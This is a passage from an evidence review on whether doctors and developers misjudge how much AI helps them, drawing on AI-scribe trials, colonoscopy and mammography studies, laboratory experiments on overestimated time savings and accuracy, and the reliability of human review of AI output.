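A doctor's beliefs about AI are harder to check in a clinic than in test cases written by researchers, who know the right answers. Her mistakes with real patients may come to light years later or never. Her working time is easier to check, because the software that holds patients' records logs how long she spends on each note. Most doctors who use AI to draft their notes say it saves them time. On average they are right, but the better-controlled studies put the saving at around 20 minutes a day or less, and a doctor's own impression is a poor guide to how much her logged time has changed. Researchers have also used records to study AI's effect on diagnosis, but those records don't include what the doctors themselves noticed.

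### Two note-drafting products at UCLA

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, tested two of them at the University of California, Los Angeles, from November 2024 to January 2025. They randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. They took writing time from the logs and used questionnaires to measure workload and exhaustion. The table compares each product with the control group.

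| Measure | Nabla | DAX |
|---|---|---|
| Logged time per note | −9.5% | −1.7% |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −31.7 | −39.9 |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.23 | −0.32 |
| Working conditions and burnout (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.69 | +2.83 |

Physicians with DAX reported about as much relief as those with Nabla, although their writing time hardly changed. The 95% confidence interval for DAX was −9.4% to +5.9%, so DAX may have saved some time or none. *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the paper, reports a direct difference of 7.8% between the products, which was only just significant.

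These questionnaire scores measure strain, so they can't show whether physicians misjudged how much time they saved. The physicians also knew which group they were in. Those who received a scribe may have answered more favourably for that reason, and some in the control group may have answered less favourably out of disappointment. Lukac and colleagues say that larger trials need to confirm the improvements in well-being.

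A physician could easily overestimate how much time Nabla saves. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average note took Nabla users 4 minutes 30 seconds before the trial and 3 minutes 49 seconds during it. A physician who compared those figures would conclude that Nabla saved 41 seconds per note, or 15%. But the control group also became 18 seconds faster, so Nabla saved only about 23 seconds. A developer who credits AI with all of a year's increase in output makes the same mistake.

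A physician could also correctly remember a larger saving than the average, because Nabla users turned it on in only 29.5% of their visits. If the whole 23-second saving came from those visits, Nabla saved an average of about 78 seconds on each.

### The Wisconsin trial

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Ryan Baumann, 2026) describes a trial with 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin, 48 of them physicians. Researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to receive an AI scribe made by Abridge in one of three waves. Those still waiting served as the comparison group.

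The scribe reduced the time clinicians spent on notes by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day (95% confidence interval 15 to 26 minutes). After-hours work fell by about 11 minutes, which was not statistically significant. Both figures exclude a few extreme values that arose when the researchers converted the logs to a standard working day. With those values included, the fall in after-hours work was significant.

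According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, and professional fulfilment rose, but not significantly.

After the trial, the researchers interviewed ten participants, who described after-hours work as "rare" since they had started using the scribe. This sounds like a much bigger change than the average of 11 minutes a day for all 66 clinicians. The ten used the scribe in most or nearly all of their visits and may have gained more than the others, so the average doesn't show whether their impressions were right.

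### Reported and logged savings for the same physicians

*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (Adler-Milstein, DeMasi and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' impressions with their logged time. The study covered 310 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) who had chosen to use a scribe. About three months after they started, 252 of them answered a survey question about how it affected their documentation time, with five possible answers ranging from "significantly increases" to "significantly decreases". The researchers then calculated how each physician's logged time had changed between the 12 weeks before adoption and a 12-week period after it, leaving out the first four weeks with the tool.

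In the survey, 86.5% of physicians said that the scribe reduced their documentation time (32.5% "significantly" and 54.0% "somewhat"). As a group, they were right about the direction of the change, since average logged time fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour with patients.

Individual physicians' answers were not significantly related to their own logs (p = 0.144). Adler-Milstein and colleagues estimate that a physician whose logged time had not changed had a 31% chance of reporting a significant decrease. The chance was only 43% for a physician who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, almost as much time as the average physician had initially spent on documentation.

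In METR's first trial, by contrast, developers were wrong about the direction of the average effect but ranked their tasks fairly well by how much AI would help. The two results are not directly comparable, because each developer compared several of their own tasks, while each physician gave a single answer. A physician who answers "somewhat" cannot know whether colleagues who saved more time gave the same answer.

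Poor judgement is therefore only one possible reason for the weak relationship. Logged time also depends on which patients a physician sees, and this random variation would partly hide any real link. The researchers also left out the ten physicians who said they had lost time by using the scribe, because there were too few to analyze. Since nobody estimated the saving in minutes or per cent, the study can't show how large the perception gap was.

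The study had no control group either, so the scribe may not have caused all of the fall in logged time. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who gained access to a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five academic health systems including UCSF. Those with access spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, a 10% reduction. The before-and-after fall at UCSF works out at 39 minutes per eight hours. The two studies covered different clinicians and periods, but the gap between their results suggests that a simple before-and-after comparison exaggerates the saving.

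In the larger study, clinicians' total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes, less than the 16 minutes saved, and their after-hours work did not change significantly. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that some of the saved time went to other tasks, such as answering patients' messages or checking test results. Clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to adopt the scribe, so selection effects could have influenced these figures.

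Some physicians' estimates are close to the measured savings. One physician quoted in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) estimated a saving of 15 minutes a day, while another called the scribe "far less time-saving than I had anticipated". Others evidently expect more, since TechTarget mentions claims that scribes save physicians around an hour a day. Physicians' reports and the logs therefore both indicate that scribes save time, but the published trials and surveys don't show whether the typical physician overestimates how much.

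### Less effort without much less time

An AI scribe can help a physician even if it saves no time. She can look at the patient and correct a draft afterwards, instead of typing while the patient talks or remembering the conversation until she can write it down. The note might take her four minutes either way, but correcting a draft demands less concentration and memory. Adler-Milstein and colleagues think this relief may feel like saved time, which would explain why some physicians report a large saving that their logs don't show.

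Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-site study, considers the time savings too small to fully explain the changes in burnout found in other studies. The clinicians interviewed in Wisconsin described less stress and more attention to their patients. Nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost the software. A hospital that wants to keep its doctors has good reason to value these benefits, regardless of the time savings recorded in the logs.

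The benefit could disappear if managers scheduled more visits because physicians said they were saving time. Suppose a clinic adds one 20-minute visit to each day. If the scribe saves 16 minutes, the physicians work longer than before. Adler-Milstein and colleagues warn that asking physicians to see more patients could cancel out the gain in well-being, especially if those who feel relieved are not the ones who save time. In their data, the physicians who had been slowest at documentation saved the most time.

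Physicians also still have to check the drafts. Those in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". UCLA Health says omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common.

### Colonoscopies without AI

Mistakes in diagnosis are harder to identify from clinical records than the time a doctor spends on a task. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. If the doctor misses one, the record looks the same as a healthy patient's. Researchers therefore use the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI programs that mark possible growths on the screen are meant to raise this rate.

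Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined whether using such a program affects how well doctors perform without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the program was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

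One explanation is that the doctors had come to depend on the program and searched less carefully without it. But the study was observational, and the rate may have fallen for other reasons. The patients examined after the program arrived may have been less likely to have adenomas, or detection may have varied with the season or already been declining. The drop remained after adjustment for known differences between the examinations, but unrecorded differences could still account for it.

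Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors noticed the fall, but they were unlikely to notice it from experience alone. Each doctor performed an average of 34 of the later examinations and would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients at the old rate and about eight at the new rate. A difference of two patients in three months could easily arise by chance.

A later Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

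| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), not adjusted for differences between patients. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the original odds. A lasting drop as large as the Polish one therefore seems unlikely among the experienced doctors here, though a smaller one is possible.

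The trial differed from the Polish study in when it measured doctors' work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies done without AI while the same doctors were using it for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might appear during regular use and fade after doctors stop using AI. They also had limited data on some of the inexperienced doctors, three of whom performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Any loss of skill among the inexperienced doctors could have been hidden by what they learned during the trial, which took them about two years.

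Pedersen and colleagues describe one study with a design closer to that of the Polish study. In this three-year study, Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, but improvement from practice may again have hidden a loss. The Polish result is therefore a reason for concern, but it has not been confirmed.

### Computer-aided mammography

Hospitals have widely adopted diagnostic software in the past without clear evidence that it made doctors more accurate. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Such programs spread quickly after Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for their use.

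In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton and colleagues (2007) analysed about 429,000 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so more women without cancer received a false alarm, and biopsies increased by about a fifth. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed.

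A study of later, digital mammograms also found no benefit from the software, even though radiologists might by then have learned which marks to ignore. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) used the records of about 324,000 women. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without the software. Their sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

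Neither study was randomized, and the records don't show whether radiologists believed the software helped them. Its popularity is weak evidence that they did, because facilities were paid extra to use it. These results also don't apply to current programs, which work differently. In the Swedish screening trial with over 100,000 participants, AI support increased the number of cancers found.

### What records and test cases can each settle

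Clinical records show what happens when the AI makes mistakes at its normal rate and doctors are busy, interrupted and used to the tool. Only records can show whether doctors who save 16 minutes on notes finish work earlier or answer more messages, and whether detection changes over months of use. A reader study that lasts an afternoon can't detect a slow loss of skill, and doctors who do better with AI on selected mammograms may not do better in a screening programme, where nearly all the women are healthy.

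Test cases are better than patient records for studying a single decision. Researchers can use them to check whether a doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI, and whether her confidence in that case was justified. A patient's record usually contains only the doctor's final diagnosis.

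## Laboratory experiments on why people misjudge

Developers and doctors could misjudge how much AI helps them for several reasons. They never see how the same work would have gone without it. They may assume the work went faster because it felt easier, forget the time they spent waiting or correcting, or trust an answer because it is long and fluent. They may also mistake information from the AI for their own knowledge, or feel reassured when its answer matches theirs, even though both contain the same error.

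Researchers have tested several of these explanations on members of the public, whom they can recruit in large numbers for short tasks. The results suggest that people underestimate how long it takes to use an AI and overestimate its accuracy. There is weaker evidence that they mistake its knowledge for their own.

### Errors about work with AI and work without it

To say how much time AI saves, a person has to judge how long a task takes with it and how long it takes without it. The perception gap combines the errors in the two judgements:

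perception gap = (estimated − actual time without AI) − (estimated − actual time with AI)

If the gap arose mostly because people can't observe how long a task would have taken without AI, they would mainly misjudge that time. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared predicted and measured times in *The efficiency-gain illusion* for 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medalist or summarising a short text. They asked 600 American adults to predict how long the tasks would take, and randomly assigned 1,001 to do them alone or with GPT-4o.

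| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99.0 s | 93.7 s |
| Time with AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s |
| Time saved | 55.7 s | 7.5 s |

People expected to save 56% of their time by using AI but saved 8%, and even that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Their estimates of how long they would take alone were nearly right. Their error about working with AI accounts for 42.9 of the 48.2 seconds between the expected and actual savings. On the easier versions of the tasks, people with AI took ten seconds longer than those without it.

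The participants were more optimistic about some kinds of help than others. When they imagined getting help from a highly intelligent person, they expected it to cut the time from 94 seconds to only 83.

The counterfactual matters more for estimates made after a task, when people know roughly how long it took with AI and have to imagine only how long it would have taken without it. METR's developers kept good track of their working time but still thought that AI had saved them some, so they must have overestimated how long they would have needed without it. This fits the counterfactual explanation but does not test it. METR could test it by telling some developers how long they took under each condition and seeing whether their later estimates improve.

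Using AI did not correct people's forecasts. Yu and colleagues had another 592 people start by doing two tasks with AI, doing two tasks alone, or filling in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks, with or without AI as they chose. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although the people who chose AI took about seven seconds longer. They had practised only with AI, so they had not seen how quickly they could work alone. But people who had started alone were no less likely to use AI than those who had filled in the questionnaire instead of practising.

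### Less effort, and time that people leave out

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller study by the same team, with similar tasks. People with AI took about as long as people without it but rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time. Participants who said they disliked thinking hard expected AI to save more time, though this link was barely statistically significant.

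The larger study only partly supports the idea. People correctly predicted how little effort the tasks would take with AI (1.76 predicted, 1.74 reported), but the tasks took twice as long as they expected. They may have inferred a short time from the low effort. However, they overestimated the effort of working alone (2.66 predicted, 2.36 reported) without significantly overestimating the time. Starting with AI also distorted people's later judgements of time, but the researchers did not detect an effect on their judgements of effort.

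To show that effort causes the error, researchers would have to vary the effort while keeping the time the same. For example, they could give some participants a button that sends the task to the chatbot, and make them wait as long as others take to type it. The explanation remains an inference for developers and doctors, because neither METR's trial nor the scribe trial at UCLA tested whether easier work made people think they had saved time.

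People's estimates may also leave out part of the time they spend with an AI. Waiting explains little of the error on these short tasks, because GPT-4o took an average of 2.9 seconds to answer in the smaller study. In the larger study, people spent 48.7 seconds on prompting and 37.6 seconds on reading the answer and finishing the task. Prompting alone took longer than people had expected the whole task to take, even though they copied 41% of the prompts from the instructions.

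Reading the answer can also take more time than the AI saves. In the smaller study, people expected AI to save 136 seconds on a logic puzzle, but it added 111 seconds. GPT-4o tended to give long answers that were hard to follow, and participants spent nearly two minutes more on reading and using them than on writing prompts.

These timings show which steps people would have had to forget, but not whether they did. Yu and colleagues did not report asking the forecasters which steps they had counted. METR's recordings show developers waiting for output and reviewing it, but not whether they remembered that time when they answered the exit survey. Waiting could matter much more than it did here with an agent that runs for many minutes.

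### Reasoning problems with ChatGPT

People can misjudge their accuracy as well as their speed. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had ChatGPT-4o open beside each problem and had to consult it at least once before answering. The researchers compared them with an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI. A second study included its own comparison group without AI and offered a small bonus for accurate self-assessment.

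| Participants | Average score, out of 20 | Their own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 |

In the first study, participants also estimated how many problems they would have solved without ChatGPT. Their average estimate was 11.6, so they thought ChatGPT had added 4.9 right answers. The earlier sample, which worked without ChatGPT, scored 9.45, so the tool seems to have added about 3.5. The perception gap is 1.4 problems, or 7 percentage points. It is much smaller than the overestimate of their score because they also overestimated how well they would have done without ChatGPT.

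In the second study, people overestimated their score by about the same amount with ChatGPT (3.8 problems) as without it (3.9). Fernandes and colleagues correctly stress that AI users overestimate themselves, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the AI was the cause. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI and only five of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly.

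Participants apparently expected a high score because they overrated ChatGPT. After the first study, they estimated on average that it would have solved 17.7 problems by itself, but it actually solved 13.65. (The average includes some impossible estimates above 20, but two of the four score groups showed no sign of these and also averaged about 18.) In a written comment, 59% described relying heavily on ChatGPT, such as by copying in the question and accepting the answer. Someone who does this and believes ChatGPT gets 18 problems right will expect to score about 18.

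Participants had only a weak sense of which answers were wrong. Their confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues also calculated how often a person's confidence in a randomly chosen right answer exceeded their confidence in a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, the area under the curve (AUC), averaged 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination.

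People do not always overestimate their performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-item final test and on average underestimated them. Those without AI underestimated their score by 0.93 items and those with AI alone by 0.53, but the differences between the study's five conditions were not significant (p = 0.22). Participants' confidence distinguished right from wrong answers about equally well with AI (AUC 0.70) and without it (0.75). Like the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, this experiment gives no clear sign that AI changes how well people assess themselves.

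### Skill, AI literacy and self-assessment

Without AI, people who score low on a test usually overestimate themselves more than people who score high, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues examined it with a statistical model in which each person has a skill θ:

actual share right = Φ(θ)

believed share right = Φ((θ + *b*) ÷ σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A bias *b* above zero raises everyone's estimate. Noise σ above 1 flattens the estimates, so weak and strong performers give more similar answers. The fitted values are *b* = 0.23 and σ = 1.78 for the earlier sample without AI, and *b* = 0.45 and σ = 1.01 for the people with ChatGPT. The table shows what these values imply.

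| Actual share right | Believed share without AI | Believed share with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 47% |
| 60% | 61% | 76% |
| 90% | 80% | 96% |

Without AI, weak performers overestimated themselves and strong ones underestimated themselves. In the study's model, everyone using ChatGPT overestimated themselves, and the error shrank near the top only because nobody can score above 100%. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared with ChatGPT.

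A simpler reason may be that the scores no longer measured the participants' own skill. Of the 246 people with ChatGPT, 136 scored exactly 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. Most of them probably submitted much the same ChatGPT answers. In the raw scores, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated its score by 4.5 problems, compared with 1.7 for the highest-scoring group.

The higher bias with ChatGPT is also open to doubt, because it depends on the earlier sample. For a person with that sample's average score, the model implies an overestimate of only about one problem, whereas the group without AI in the second study overestimated by almost four.

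People who reported knowing more about AI did not judge their own performance more accurately. Participants in the first study rated their AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire, and those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their task scores slightly more (r = 0.21). This correlation accounts for about 4% of the differences between people, and Fernandes and colleagues advise caution in interpreting it. The questionnaire's other two parts, critical appraisal and practical use, were not significantly related to overestimation. In Aalto University's announcement of the study, researcher Robin Welsch suggested that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with AI.

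The correlation does not show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, because someone who rates their technical knowledge generously may also rate their test score generously. In the smaller study of short tasks by Yu and colleagues, neither how often people used AI nor their score on an AI attitude scale predicted the size of their error. The two results suggest that familiarity with AI does little to prevent misjudgment. Neither study looked specifically at developers or doctors, and a test of practical skill might give a different result from a questionnaire.

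### Long and fluent answers

People may overrate ChatGPT partly because of the way it writes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o were right. Each participant read 40 questions from multiple-choice exams or trivia quizzes, each with a model's answer and explanation.

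On the multiple-choice questions, participants overestimated the models' accuracy. With GPT-3.5, their stated probabilities were off by about 29 percentage points. Steyvers and colleagues calculated this figure by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the differences between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Participants also struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.60.

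The models' internal probabilities were a better guide to whether an answer was correct, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. A language model calculates how likely each possible answer is, but users normally see only the text. In an illustrative example from Steyvers and colleagues, the model assigns its answer a probability of 46%, while the reader thinks the answer is 95% likely to be correct.

The size of the overestimate depends on the questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of questions at each level of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Participants used to a chatbot that is usually right would have overrated it on this set even if they judged it well in daily life. The models tested are also several generations old.

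Question difficulty doesn't explain the effect of length. In a second experiment, each question appeared about equally often with a long explanation, a short one, or none, only the answer and the model's confidence level. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths of these versions were 115, 34 and nine words. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

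The experiment also varied the level of confidence expressed in the model's answers. Participants rated an answer as less likely to be correct when it began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am somewhat sure", and as more likely when the wording was sure. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In that subset, participants' confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

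This result is promising, but it is a simulation, because no participant used a model that always matched its wording to its confidence. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and their answers were no more accurate in the matched subset, because they seldom knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A doctor or developer who knows the subject might make better use of a warning that an answer is doubtful.

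The remedy also requires the model to judge its own accuracy well. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that commercially available models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Wording that faithfully reported such confidence would still overstate the model's accuracy on hard questions, where readers most need the warning.

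The nearest evidence on answer length among doctors comes from Chanda and colleagues, who found a link between supportive citations and accepting wrong advice but did not vary length. For developers, the effect of length is only an inference from experiments with the public.

### Mistaking the AI's knowledge for one's own

The idea that people confuse a tool's knowledge with their own comes from research on web search. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports nine experiments in which people who had searched the internet for explanations rated their own knowledge more highly afterwards. The effect extended to unrelated questions and remained when the researchers controlled for time spent and content read. It occurred even when a search had turned up nothing useful, apparently because participants mistook access to information for understanding.

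*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four experiments that replicated the effect. People who searched the internet for explanations rated their ability to explain things higher than people who read the same explanations without searching.

A chatbot could have a stronger effect, because it delivers a finished answer in the user's own terms, or a weaker one, because the user can see that something else wrote it. In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, participants initially thought they could solve 11.64 of the 20 problems without AI. After working through all 20 with ChatGPT, their estimate was 11.61. This hints that they did not mistake ChatGPT's reasoning for their own, which should have raised the estimate.

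This evidence is weak because the problems may have seemed harder than expected, which would have lowered the estimate and hidden a rise. Participants also judged how many problems they would have solved, while Fisher and colleagues asked people how well they could explain things. In a stronger test, people would work with an AI, lose access to it, and predict their score on new problems. Researchers would then compare the prediction with the actual score.

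Developers and doctors could be tested in the same way. A developer who has accepted an agent's code could predict how well they would explain or repair it, and then try. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies can't show whether doctors make this mistake, because neither reported what the doctors thought of their own skill.

### Agreement taken as confirmation

Agreement between a person and an AI is weaker evidence that their answer is correct if both tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a doctor answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI answers 80% correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right in 56% of cases and both are wrong in 6%. So when they agree, they are right about 90% of the time (56 ÷ 62).

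Now suppose they tend to err on the same hard cases, and both are wrong in 15% of cases. Each is still as accurate as before, so both are right in 65%. When they agree, they are right only 65 ÷ 80 = 81% of the time. A doctor who assumes independence will feel 90% sure and be overconfident by 9 percentage points.

Evidence from doctors supports this explanation more directly than the others, because the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made this error with an AI that had read the same X-rays. Everett and colleagues did not measure how much it reassured physicians when GPT-4 repeated their diagnoses.

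Developers run a similar risk when one assistant writes both a function and its tests. If the assistant misunderstands the task, the code will pass the tests and still be wrong. The experiments with programmers did not test this problem separately, so the risk to developers is an inference.

### Statistical explanations

Part of the gap between perceived and actual performance may come from how researchers measure it, for example through regression to the mean. Suppose everyone taking a 20-item test has the same ability and correctly expects to score 14. By luck, some score 12 and others 16. The low scorers will seem to have overestimated themselves and the high scorers to have underestimated themselves, although everyone judged their ability accurately. Critics of the Dunning-Kruger effect argue that it arises at least partly in this way.

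Luck of this kind cancels out over the whole group, so it can't explain why participants in both studies by Fernandes and colleagues overestimated their scores by more than three problems on average. Researchers who want to compare strong and weak performers can avoid the problem by sorting people on one set of items and measuring them on another, as the study of 140 radiologists did.

Similarly, people who know little about how AI performs on a particular task may sensibly assume it performs as well as it usually does. They will then overestimate it where it does badly and underestimate it where it does well. METR's developers and the freelancers studied by Peng and colleagues fit this pattern, because the two groups' beliefs about AI's help differed far less than its measured effects did. The pattern would explain why the first group overestimated the help and the second underestimated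 it, without a separate bias for each, but two studies that differ in so many ways are only weak evidence for it.

A test's maximum score also limits how much people can overestimate themselves. In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, participants with ChatGPT solved an average of 13.3 problems out of 20, so they could overestimate their scores by at most 6.7 on average. Participants without it solved 9.7 and could overestimate by up to 10.3. Both groups overestimated by almost the same number of problems, but this was 57% of the maximum possible with ChatGPT and 38% without it. Whether ChatGPT made people more overconfident therefore depends on how researchers adjust for the limit. Researchers could avoid much of this difficulty by giving easier problems to the group without AI and harder ones to the group with it, so that both score near the middle of the scale.

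The limits of the time scale can't explain people's forecasts for short tasks. A task can't take less than zero seconds, which limits how far people can underestimate its time but not how far they can overestimate it. Yet people predicted that short tasks done with AI would take half as long as they actually did.

Ambiguous questions are harder to dismiss as an explanation. Someone who predicts how long a task takes "with AI" may count only the time until the answer appears and leave out reading it and typing the result. Yu and colleagues also report that people underestimate how often they use AI, because one group chose it for 33% of tasks and another used it for 47%. But the researchers had asked the first group how they would *prefer* to do each task, not to predict how they would do it. They also counted a single prompt as AI use, even if the person typed it out of curiosity and ignored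 the reply.

A single study could test these alternatives together. Researchers would choose tasks on which AI ranges from harmful to very helpful, randomly assign whether people use AI, and tell them exactly when timing starts and stops. Each person would estimate their time or score with and without AI, in the same unit. If people only base their estimates on AI's usual performance, their errors should cancel out over a representative mix of tasks. If they still overestimate the help on average, regression and unclear wording are not enough to explain the error.

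## What the findings imply for human review of AI output

Companies and hospitals often rely on a person to check AI output before anyone acts on it. A developer reads an agent's code before adding it to the project, and a doctor reads a drafted note before signing it. People who misjudge how well they work with AI may also misjudge how well they check its output, which would make this safeguard weaker than they think.

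Review prevents harm only if the reviewer detects the errors. If reviewers and their managers decide how much to check partly by how well they think the reviewer does this, overconfidence will lead them to check too little and release more errors than they expect. Experiments support the claim that reviewers miss many errors. There is less evidence about how people decide how much to check, and the conclusion that they check too little is mostly an inference from the findings on confidence.

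### A worked example

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer checks all of them. She believes she catches 90% of the errors, but she catches 60%. She expects five errors to remain, and 20 do. In general:

errors remaining = errors × (1 − share of the errors in the outputs checked × catch rate)

Her belief also affects how many reviewers her manager assigns. If the manager will accept five remaining errors, one reviewer seems enough. At the true catch rate of 60%, two reviewers working independently would leave eight of the 50 errors (50 × 0.4 × 0.4), and three would leave about three. Extra reviewers would help less if they all missed the same difficult errors.

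Now suppose she is short of time and checks only the 300 outputs she feels unsure about. She assumes that all the errors are among them, so she still expects five to remain. In fact, the 300 contain 30 of the 50 errors. She catches 18 of these, so 32 of the 50 remain.

| Outputs checked | Errors among them | Errors she expects to remain | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 |
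| All 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| The 300 she feels unsure about | 30 | 5 | 32 |
| 300 chosen at random | 15 | 36 or 37 | 41 |

When the reviewer uses her doubts to choose which 300 outputs to check, she catches 18 errors, nine more than if she chose at random. But this approach also produces the largest gap between her expected and actual results, because she overestimates both her catch rate and her ability to tell where the errors are. Reviewing won't correct these overestimates, because she sees the 18 errors she catches but not the 32 she misses.

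The assumption that her doubts cover 30 of the 50 errors is not especially pessimistic. *Designing Against Deskilling* found that the confidence of people using AI separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.70. If confidence in right answers and in wrong ones follows bell curves of equal width, about 57% of the errors would then be among the 300 least certain outputs. With the AUC of 0.62 that Fernandes and colleagues found among ChatGPT users, only about 45% would be there, and the reviewer would leave about 36 errors.

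### How well people find errors in AI-written code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors of the kind who did work for ChatGPT reviewed code containing planted bugs. They spent a median of 50 minutes on each task but caught far fewer of the bugs than either ordinary ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. The contractors had experience with Python but sometimes didn't know the software library in question, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. A maintainer who has worked on a project for years would presumably find more.

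Reviewers also miss errors because they don't look for them. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes coding sessions with 14 developers in which the AI's code had security problems that the task did not mention. Only two caught any. One saw at once that the code for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could pose as another user. The other asked the AI about further security concerns, and its reply covered a type of attack the participant had not thought of. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that was still vulnerable.

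Telling developers that security matters may not be enough. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed security-related tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. They knew the researchers would assess security, yet only a few explicitly considered it when working with Copilot. Nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without the tool, so AI was not the source of the problem. Many participants did not realise their finished code was insecure.

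Reviewers may spend longer on AI-written code without searching it more carefully. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code could not explain the result.

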